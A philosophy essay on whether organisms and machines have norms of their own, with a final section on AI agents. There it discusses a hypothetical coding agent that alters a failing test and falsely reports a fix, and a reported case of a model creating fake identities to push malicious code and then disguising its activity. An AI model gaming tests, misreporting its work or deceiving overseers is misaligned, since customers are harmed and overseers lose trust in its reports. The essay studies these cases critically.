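Another problem is that if self-maintenance alone created norms, a smoking habit would have a norm of its own, which the smoker would violate by giving up. As the nicotine from one cigarette wears off, a smoker becomes restless. The next cigarette relieves the restlessness and strengthens the habit, so the habit helps to produce the conditions for its own continuation. Yet a week in hospital without cigarettes, which threatens the habit, is good for the smoker.

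A defender could reply that the habit is only a part of the smoker, and that the smoker maintains both herself and the habit. That seems right about smoking. But Barandiaran and Egbert suggest looking for distinctively cognitive norms in patterns of behaviour that maintain themselves, which would make this reply harder to give. They would need to explain why some self-sustaining patterns set standards for a person while others merely harm her.

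The account does better with Swampman. Since he needs his heart to pump, pumping is its function from the moment lightning creates him, just as it is the function of his daughter's heart. But staying alive does not settle what his thoughts are about, since he could survive whether "my wife" refers to Davidson's wife or to her sister.

Millikan's account better explains the case of the baby whose malformed heart cannot pump. In his 2012 essay, Christensen says that if an artificial heart takes over, the dysfunction goes away, since the body again has the circulation it needs. This is true of the body as a whole, but a surgeon would still call the original heart defective, and Millikan's account can explain why.

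### A standard or only a condition?

A Kantian can accept everything in Barandiaran and Egbert's model and still deny that the cell has a norm. "The cell will die unless it finds food" states a condition for something to last. So does "The snowman will melt unless the weather stays cold", but a snowman does not fail at anything when it thaws. In Kant's hypothetical imperatives, such a condition yields an "ought" only for someone who wills the end, and a bacterium does not will to live.

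Barandiaran and Egbert agree that the norms they describe are conditional. They defend these norms with an idea they trace to Kant, that a norm can rest on what makes something possible. For instance, if everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate, and this is supposed to explain the rule against lying. In the same way, they argue, a cell's norms come from what makes the cell possible. But the fact about lying gives people a reason to be truthful only if they have a reason to communicate, and nothing in the model corresponds to that reason.

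Christensen considers the objection that things can be good or bad for a cell only in the sense that a hammer is bad for a rock. He answers that we cannot understand how a living thing works unless we see how its parts contribute to its survival, so words such as "benefit" and "dysfunction" are informative. By contrast, he thinks we could replace Millikan's "malfunction" with "changed function" and lose nothing. But "bad" seems just as dispensable in describing the model cell, since we can use the equation to work out which cells will die and how much food would save them without calling death bad.

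His other answer is better. A living thing repairs damage, avoids poisons and looks for food, and in this limited way it evaluates things for itself. Much of what a bacterium does, for example, makes sense only as a way of staying alive. We may choose to care whether a snowman lasts, but nothing about the snowman itself marks lasting as better than melting.

Christensen also separates valuation, which concerns what is good or bad, from prescription, which concerns what ought to happen. A drought can be bad for an elm even if nobody ought to water it. If the organisational account explains only valuation, Kant's point about willing does not refute it, because things can be bad for an organism that wills nothing.

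The Kantian can still ask whether the badness is in the elm or in our way of judging it. In *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024), Moss asks whether recent talk of autonomy has moved beyond Kant's view that purposes are only a guide for judgement. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* presents the organisational approach as a direct answer to Kant's antinomy, because it explains how mechanism and purpose combine in an organised system. The model shows, on a tiny scale, how reactions between parts can produce a whole that keeps itself going. But the more completely it explains this, the more the cell resembles the watch. The cell's death follows from the equation as lawfully as its survival does. The organisational account adds a non-arbitrary reason for comparing the two outcomes, since the cell exists only through the activity that keeps it alive, but this gives the cell a stake in the outcome,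 not an obligation.

### Standards that a system enforces

Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, looks for norms in how a system responds to failure rather than in what it needs. In an imagined factory, some robots build cars while others patrol the floor. When an inspector detects faulty work, it sends the worker away for repair or scrap. Winning argues that the inspectors' pattern of accepting and rejecting sets a standard for the workers. This would be true even if the factory had come together by chance, so Swampman poses no difficulty for the proposal.

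Real cells contain something similar. A protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and sensor molecules respond when too many proteins have not folded properly. The cell may then make more of the molecules that help with folding, slow its production of new proteins, or stop dividing. If the problem is bad enough, it destroys itself in an orderly way. Since this last response kills the cell, the standard the cell enforces is not simply to stay alive.

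Winning prefers enforcement mainly because it settles how to describe a function. Suppose some mice evolve to hear one pitch especially well because the local hawks make a noise at that pitch. The hawks then become almost silent at that pitch, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if selection favoured detecting hawks, but not if selection favoured detecting noise at that pitch. The evolutionary history fits both descriptions. A sensor molecule, by contrast, responds to some differences and ignores others, which fixes what counts as the same kind of fault. Winning calls this the system's own perspective, without implying that the system has a mind.

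Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, also bases natural norms on correction. For Bauer, a natural counterpart to judging that something is wrong would need a state from which things can deviate and something that brings them back. Those two conditions alone would seem to give a thermostat a norm. Winning excludes simple feedback because nothing in the feedback system determines how far the temperature must drift before the drift counts as a malfunction.

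The heart is difficult for Winning to explain, because no part of the body monitors it as a whole and rejects bad pumping. Winning proposes that many small checks inside the heart's cells add up to a standard for the organ, but grants that nobody can yet trace how. They may not always do so. Some babies are born with a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers, and every cell around the hole may pass its own checks while the heart wrongly pumps blood through it.

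Enforcement can also go wrong. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. If the immune system's pattern of rejection set the standard, those cells would count as faulty and destroying them would count as quality control. Winning accepts that an enforced standard need not be good for the system, just as the inspecting robots might enforce rules that ruin the factory. But then we need the organisational account, or something like it, to explain why the patient is ill. She has an interest in keeping the cells because her body needs them, even though her immune system rejects them.

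### From staying alive to having reasons

Neither a bacterium nor a sensor molecule acts because it understands a standard. In *Nature and Normativity* (2018), Okrent tries to account for reasons by starting with organisms and adding abilities one at a time. According to Garson, the book starts from the idea that some ways of acting keep a living thing alive and others kill it, so there is already a right and a wrong way for it to act. Responding to a norm then means doing something partly because one should.

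On Okrent's view, even a bacterium responds to norms in a very limited way, since it would have behaved differently if its survival had required something else. Unlike a bacterium, an animal that learns by association can learn from its mistakes, although it may learn the wrong lesson, as a rat does when it starts avoiding corn because of an infection. An instrumentally rational animal can work out what different actions would lead to before trying them. Okrent thinks such an animal has beliefs and desires.

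Social animals also have norms that do not directly concern survival. A baboon's rank determines how it should behave towards others. A carpenter is supposed to make things out of wood, and to make them by the accepted methods. These two demands can conflict when someone finds a faster method that breaks with custom, and people then have to decide whether to change the custom. Okrent connects these norms to survival indirectly, because a group of social animals lasts only if its members fill their roles.

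Christensen defends a similar continuity with the example of food poisoning. A woman may refuse an oyster because she knows it is bad. If she eats it by mistake, her stomach may reject it anyway, and the nausea may teach her to avoid oysters. Her reasoning and her stomach respond to the same fact, that the oyster would harm her. This makes it plausible that thinking about what to eat grew out of simpler ways of staying alive.

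It does not show that all her reasons come from staying alive. Suppose she goes on hunger strike to free a prisoner. She knows that every meal she refuses brings her closer to death, and this gives her a reason to eat, but she judges that she has a better reason not to. Okrent could say that groups last longer when their members are willing to make sacrifices. That might explain why people can act as she does. But when she decides whether to accept the next meal, she is asking whether the prisoner's freedom is worth her life, and she cannot answer that by finding out which choice would help her group last.

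## What the accounts imply for artificial agents

Kant, Sellars and Millikan wrote mostly about living things and ordinary tools, so we have to infer much of what their accounts imply about language models. A language model can lay out the arguments for and against a hunger strike even though it doesn't eat, whereas a bacterium can die but can't argue.

Suppose a firm trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing, and then to repair software, giving it points whenever a repaired program passes a set of tests. The firm then uses the model as an agent that takes many steps without anyone approving each one. A customer asks it to fix a program that charges some shoppers twice. The agent can't find the fault, so it alters the failing test, reruns the tests and reports that the program is fixed. The program still charges some shoppers twice, so the agent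 has let down the customer and the firm, but it has done what earned points in training.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

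### A machine that writes its own rules

Kant's remarks about the "thinking automaton" suggest that he would have considered the repair agent no freer than a turnspit, even though it can talk. Richard Evans, an AI researcher, draws a more hopeful conclusion from Kant. Evans asks how a machine's states could be about something in their own right, and not just because people interpret them that way. Evans's proposed answer is to use Kant's self-legislating agent as a specification for a machine that reprograms itself.

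The proposal depends on one thing counting as another. In chess, sliding a piece of wood across a board counts as moving a bishop because the players accept certain rules. Evans thinks a change inside a machine can count as a thought in a similar way. Suppose a machine receives only numbers from a light sensor. It writes itself the rule that a lamp stays on until something switches it off, and from then on treats some of the numbers as showing a lamp. If the machine's own rules make those numbers count as showing a lamp, nobody outside has to interpret them.

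A machine could still write rules that fit its readings perfectly but are wrong about the world. Philosophers distinguish how a thought describes something (its *de dicto* content) from which thing in the world it is about (its *de re* content). A man may think his new neighbour is a doctor when she is a plumber. His thought describes her as a doctor, but it is about her, so her actual job determines whether he is right. Evans wants a machine whose thoughts are right or wrong depending on the things they are about, and which revises them to fit the world.

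For this Evans turns to Brandom's interpretation of Hegel, on which the world gradually becomes the standard for whether thoughts are correct, through what Hegel called recollection. The girl who stopped calling whales fish can look back on her earlier use of the word as a first, mistaken attempt to classify the same animals. In doing so, she treats the whales as what she was talking about all along, so whether she was right depends on what whales are. A machine would have to look back on its own discarded rules in the same way. Compston (2024), reviewing a book that includes a related essay by Evans, says Evans claims there that Kant's metaphysics could be the basis for an AI that is, in some essential respects, a person like us.

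Hanna's *On the Impossibility of Kantbots* gives ten reasons why no digital computer could match Kant, two of which bear on Evans's machine. One is that computers are automata, and automata have no free will or practical agency. The other is that every computer works within a framework of meanings and of natural and social surroundings that it cannot supply for itself, whereas people supply such frameworks for themselves and their machines.

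The *Groundwork*'s distinction between working according to laws and acting on an idea of them leads to an objection similar to Hanna's, though Hanna does not use the distinction. A program that writes a rule and then executes it is still only working according to laws, because the rule moves the program much as a spring moves a watch.

This objection would apply to people too, because Kant thought that their decisions also follow natural laws. He placed their freedom outside time, where we cannot inspect anyone, human or machine. So the fact that a machine follows natural laws doesn't show that it lacks a will. Hanna's case rests on a separate claim, that consciousness and intelligence are forms of a living animal body. If that is true, it rules out every computer, whether or not the computer writes its own rules.

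Evans's machine can rewrite its rules, but it presumably needs a test for which rules are better, and a programmer would have to provide that test. But on Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading of Kant, people did not give themselves the Moral Law either. A child also gets her language and surroundings from other people. So a machine is not disqualified from having norms of its own just because it did not write its basic standard. The remaining difference is that somebody chose the machine's standard for their own purposes and could have chosen another.

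The repair agent is further from Kant's ideal than Evans's machine, because in this example its network does not change while it works. It can still write "Do not alter the tests" in its plan and then alter one. If asked, it can also explain that nobody would trust repair reports if every repairer did this, which is Kant's argument about the false promise. If that thought could have stopped it, the agent resembles the borrower who makes an exception for himself. But if the explanation has no influence on what it does, the agent is only repeating Kant's argument, as a recording could.

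### Trainee or critic

On Sellars's theory, the agent's report seems clearly wrong. A repair report ought to say "fixed" only when the program works. This is an ought-to-be, so the report can violate it even if the agent doesn't grasp it, and the people who train the agent ought to make sure it reports truthfully. If the agent is only a trainee, the report is wrong in the way a clock's late chime is wrong, and the firm is to blame.

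A trainee can become a speaker, and some philosophers think that language models are becoming speakers too. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explores Brandom's theory, on which meaning depends on inferences, as an alternative to the usual view that models capture which words occur together. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects Reto Gubelmann's view that training on human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices and so gives their words meaning. Its reason is that a model inherits its apparent competence from the people who wrote its training text. That reason is weak by itself, since the girl also inherited her competence from her grandfather and her teachers.

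Sambrotta (2026) gives a better reason in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to what she said, so she has to defend it or take it back. Training a model only adjusts the likelihood of its outputs. Sambrotta adds that the norms that guide a model's learning remain statistical even when people give it feedback. This claim does not fit the repair agent, whose points depended on whether programs passed tests, not on which words usually follow which. But the contrast with the child still holds, because the engineers who awarded the points did not ask the agent to defend anything.

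For Sellars, the boy who plays chess joins the metagame when he can object to an illegal move and refrain from it for the same reason. The repair agent may be able to object but not refrain. It might point out that altering a test does not repair a program when shown another agent's work, and apologise when shown its own. If it then does the same thing for the next customer, its criticism has no connection to its conduct. Correcting itself and others is therefore not enough, because the same standard must also guide what it does when nobody has raised the subject.

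Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried a small test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model gave a short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and Muhammad read it as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the model to use more moral vocabulary and told it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model cannot show what models in general can do. The method is still good, because someone who gives up a premise should also give up whatever depended on it.

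Any such change also has to last. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply John Rawls's idea that a full member of society needs two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires feelings, so a machine without feelings could in principle be a person. They also think today's systems lack both powers, and future systems will probably acquire them only if someone designs those systems to have them. One reason for doubt is that people exercise these powers over a whole life, while a running copy of a model may last for several minutes.

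Standards can last even when memories do not. A man with severe amnesia may forget every conversation within the hour and still refuse to cheat at cards the next day. A model's network also lasts from one conversation to the next. If the agent reliably left tests alone because it saw that altering them repaired nothing, the shortness of each conversation would matter less. But when a customer talks the agent out of a bad standard, the improvement usually disappears when the conversation ends.

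On Brandom's view, even lasting self-correction would not be enough to give a system norms of its own, because commitments are a standing that people confer on one another. *Asymmetric Communication* applies this view to proposals for giving AI systems richer internal models of the world, and calls such a model "a representation without a practice". Sambrotta likewise thinks that current AI models lack the standing to undertake commitments, as well as sentience, and calls their reports "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody. That seems wrong about the repair agent, since a firm that sells the agent's reports can reasonably be held to them.

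If people confer the standing, they could perhaps extend it to an agent. After a false report, the firm might forbid the agent to declare any program fixed until it had earned back that permission, much as Brandom's villagers ban an offender from the festival. Whether this would hold the agent to account depends on whether the ban worked by giving the agent a reason or only by blocking the action, as a lock does.

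### What reward selects

On Millikan's account, the agent could have standards that nobody taught it if its training was a kind of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that theories relying on evolutionary history alone are hard to apply to systems that did not evolve. Nicholas Shea's theory is more permissive, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies it to trained networks. On this view, a feature has a function if natural selection or learning from feedback preserved it because of its effects. Evolution preserves traits in a population, while training preserves combinations of weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of a network affects another.

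Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin answers that learning, like natural selection, can build up complex abilities that reliably produce results. Learning processes also have functions, which come from evolution or a designer.

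Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also compare training to selection, but they note that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. This difference probably doesn't matter to Millikan's account, which explains why a thing is there by what its ancestors did. Even if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones, we would still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood.

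The lack of copying is harder to dismiss, because Millikan's definition requires copying and training reshapes a single network. Her followers could adopt Garson's proposal that a connection can have a function because it lasted while others disappeared. Or they could say that engineers built the training program to produce whatever earns points, so its products have derived functions. The choice affects whose norm it is, because a derived function of this kind would depend on the engineers' purposes, while on Garson's proposal the selection itself creates the function.

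Philosophers also disagree about what training selects for. Books and websites often repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, and a model learning to predict this text does better if it repeats the myth. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that this stage of training favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Later training on feedback does tend to select against answers because they are false or incoherent.

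Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that it is hard to find a function directed at the world in the earlier stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate a model's immediate task of predicting a word from what it may achieve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They suggest feedback as one source of functions that involve the world. Grindrod reports that they also suggest a model might learn standards of correctness in a narrow field, such as the rules of a game, from enough records of people playing it.

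*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes part of this, arguing that current models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that models represent patterns of words before they receive feedback, and that feedback directs them towards what people believe. The Great Wall example supports this conclusion, because a rater who accepts the myth will reward a model for repeating it. Millikan's test for the hoverfly was to ask which rule explains the past successes, and here the rater's belief explains the reward better than the truth does. The repair agent is different because it earned points by getting a computer to accept a program, which did not depend on a rater's beliefs.

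### Having a goal

Butlin argues that some trained systems also have goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, could. It estimated how much reward would follow each action, and after each step it moved the estimate in the direction of this error:

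error = reward now + γ × estimated value of the best next action − old estimate

γ is usually a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the repair agent learned this way, with γ at 0.9, every estimate starting at zero, and each update adding half the error. It opens the test file, which earns nothing, and then alters a test, which earns 10 points and ends the job. Its estimate for altering the test rises from 0 to 5. On the next job, opening the file still earns nothing, but it leads to an action with an estimated value of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the file rises from 0 to 2.25. The agent is now more likely to open the file because of what it can do next.

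Engineers often use other methods to train language models, but Butlin's condition covers any learning that is sensitive to how earlier steps lead to later rewards. Under this condition, a model that has learned only to predict words has no goals, while the repair agent has the goal of getting points over a whole job.

The condition has the awkward consequence that a model can do the same things as the repair agent and still not be an agent. Suppose the firm trains a cheaper model to imitate records of the repair agent's work. The cheaper model opens the same files and alters the same tests, so the firm's customers would have the same complaints about both. But it learned by comparing its output with a correct answer, as AlexNet did, and Butlin holds that such a mimic is not an agent. Butlin also accepts the similar conclusion that Swampman would not immediately be one.

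### When reward and intention come apart

Suppose part of the agent's network tracks which test will decide the agent's score. The designers want every part to contribute to working software, and this one often does, because the failing test shows the agent where to look for the fault. But training preserved the part because it helped the agent pass tests, sometimes by repairing the program and sometimes by altering the test. When the agent alters the test for the double charge, the part does what earned points in training but not what the designers wanted.

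*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the functions that matter for AI depend on what people design, deploy or use a system for. A part can have such a function even if the designers don't know about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but the paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also gives designers' intentions the central role, holding that a language model has the proper function of producing true and relevant sentences because its programmers designed it to do so.

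The main argument for this approach is practical. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to know how a part contributes to what we now use the system for, and the part's history may be a poor guide to that. This is true of much of their work, but they also want to predict failures. An engineer who wants to know when the agent will next alter a test needs to know what earned it points. Under the proposal, a part that helped only with cheating would have no function, although the engineer would need to look for it first.

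Millikan allowed the copper bracelet to have two kinds of function, so we don't have to choose one. The part that tracks the deciding test can meet the norm from training and violate the designers' norm in the same act. The firm has a reason to retrain the agent because of the designers' norm, and the norm from training explains why the agent needs it.

The norm the designers intended comes from their purposes, so by the test of source it is not the agent's own. The norm of getting tests to pass by any means is a better candidate, because nobody wanted the agent to have it. The firm chose how to award points, but people's choices can select for traits that don't serve them. Rice farmers pulled out the weeds they could recognise and so left behind a kind of barnyard grass that looks like young rice. The resemblance serves the grass and not the farmers. If reward training creates functions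 by itself, as Garson's proposal would allow, then the agent's own norms are most likely to be the ones its designers would want to remove, and the fact that they are its own is no reason to keep them.

### Nothing to lose

The barnyard grass benefits from looking like rice because farmers kill it when they recognise it. The repair agent does not benefit from its points in any comparable way. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) address this difference in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself. They draw on enactivism, which holds that living things perceive and think by acting to keep themselves alive.

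Rafiee and Sutton think an image classifier does neither, because people supply both the labels and the standard. A control system, such as a thermostat, continuously measures the gap between the current state and a target that someone else set. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, can also assess its actions by what they later led to. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as a real step towards the norms of living things. But the designers still decide what earns a reward. Some researchers have built systems that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings better. Rafiee and Sutton say this makes the standards less rigid, but that no system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

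Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell would starve if its sensor led it to a chemical it couldn't digest. If the repair agent falsifies the measure of its success by altering the test, it harms the shoppers but not itself, because the measure wasn't tracking any need of the agent's.

The agent also does not need to work in order to continue existing. The firm can switch it off for a year and restart it from a stored file, as an owner can rewind a watch. Fourie describes an influential set of enactivist conditions for agency. A system must mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that depend on the conditions of its own existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions and concluded that current language models are not agents. Their conclusion need not contradict Butlin, who sets such biological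 theories aside and asks only whether a system learned to act for the sake of later rewards.

The organisational account does not obviously require a system to be alive, since it defines norms by how a system maintains itself, not by its chemistry. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. Suppose the repair agent had to pay for its computer out of its fees, and the firm would erase every copy if the money ran out. We could then draw a boundary around the agent's viable states, as we can for a cell. But a cell makes its own parts, and it dies if it stops, without anyone arranging it. Technicians would still replace the agent's broken parts, and the firm would have imposed the threat of erasure.

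Giving an agent more of a stake could also make it less trustworthy. An agent that had to earn fees to survive could gain by reporting "fixed" when the shoppers were still paying twice.

### Answering for the report

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet distinguishes thin normativity, which applies to any system whose outputs we can evaluate, from a stronger kind that involves accountability and justification. The agent's false report is clearly wrong in the thin sense. Keshet argues that only a system that can make commitments can be morally responsible, and that such a system must have thoughts that are meaningful to itself and be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet denies that language models meet either condition, and concludes that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them remain responsible.

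A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a random draw often settles which one it produces. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, since a smoker who tosses a coin to decide whether to smoke has not weighed any reasons. But the draw is only the last step, and its randomness does not show whether the calculations that determine the probabilities respond to reasons.

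Keshet also argues that training models to predict words teaches them regularities in language, not what is true. This argument covers only part of the repair agent's training, because the agent also earned points for what its programs did. Whether that part of the training gives the agent's states a meaning of their own depends on what reward selects, which is disputed.

The condition about taking actions as one's own is harder to meet. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* claims that models can't literally lie and can only hallucinate, which means producing false statements without intending to deceive. Mythos 5 is hard to describe this way because it altered its earlier activity after someone challenged it. This suggests that it could link that activity to itself and distinguish what the challenger would and wouldn't accept. But it may only have learned that such changes help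 it complete a task, and a system can register what others forbid without thinking that they are right to forbid it.

Fourie points out that legal agency is different from moral agency, so courts need not settle the philosophical question first. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, whether or not we think it has a conscience. Fourie regards legal agency for an individual AI system as controversial but conceivable, and thinks it may become relevant when nobody can trace a system's actions back to particular people. The double charges are not yet such a case. A court could order the firm to compensate its customer without deciding whether the agent understood what "fixed" means.
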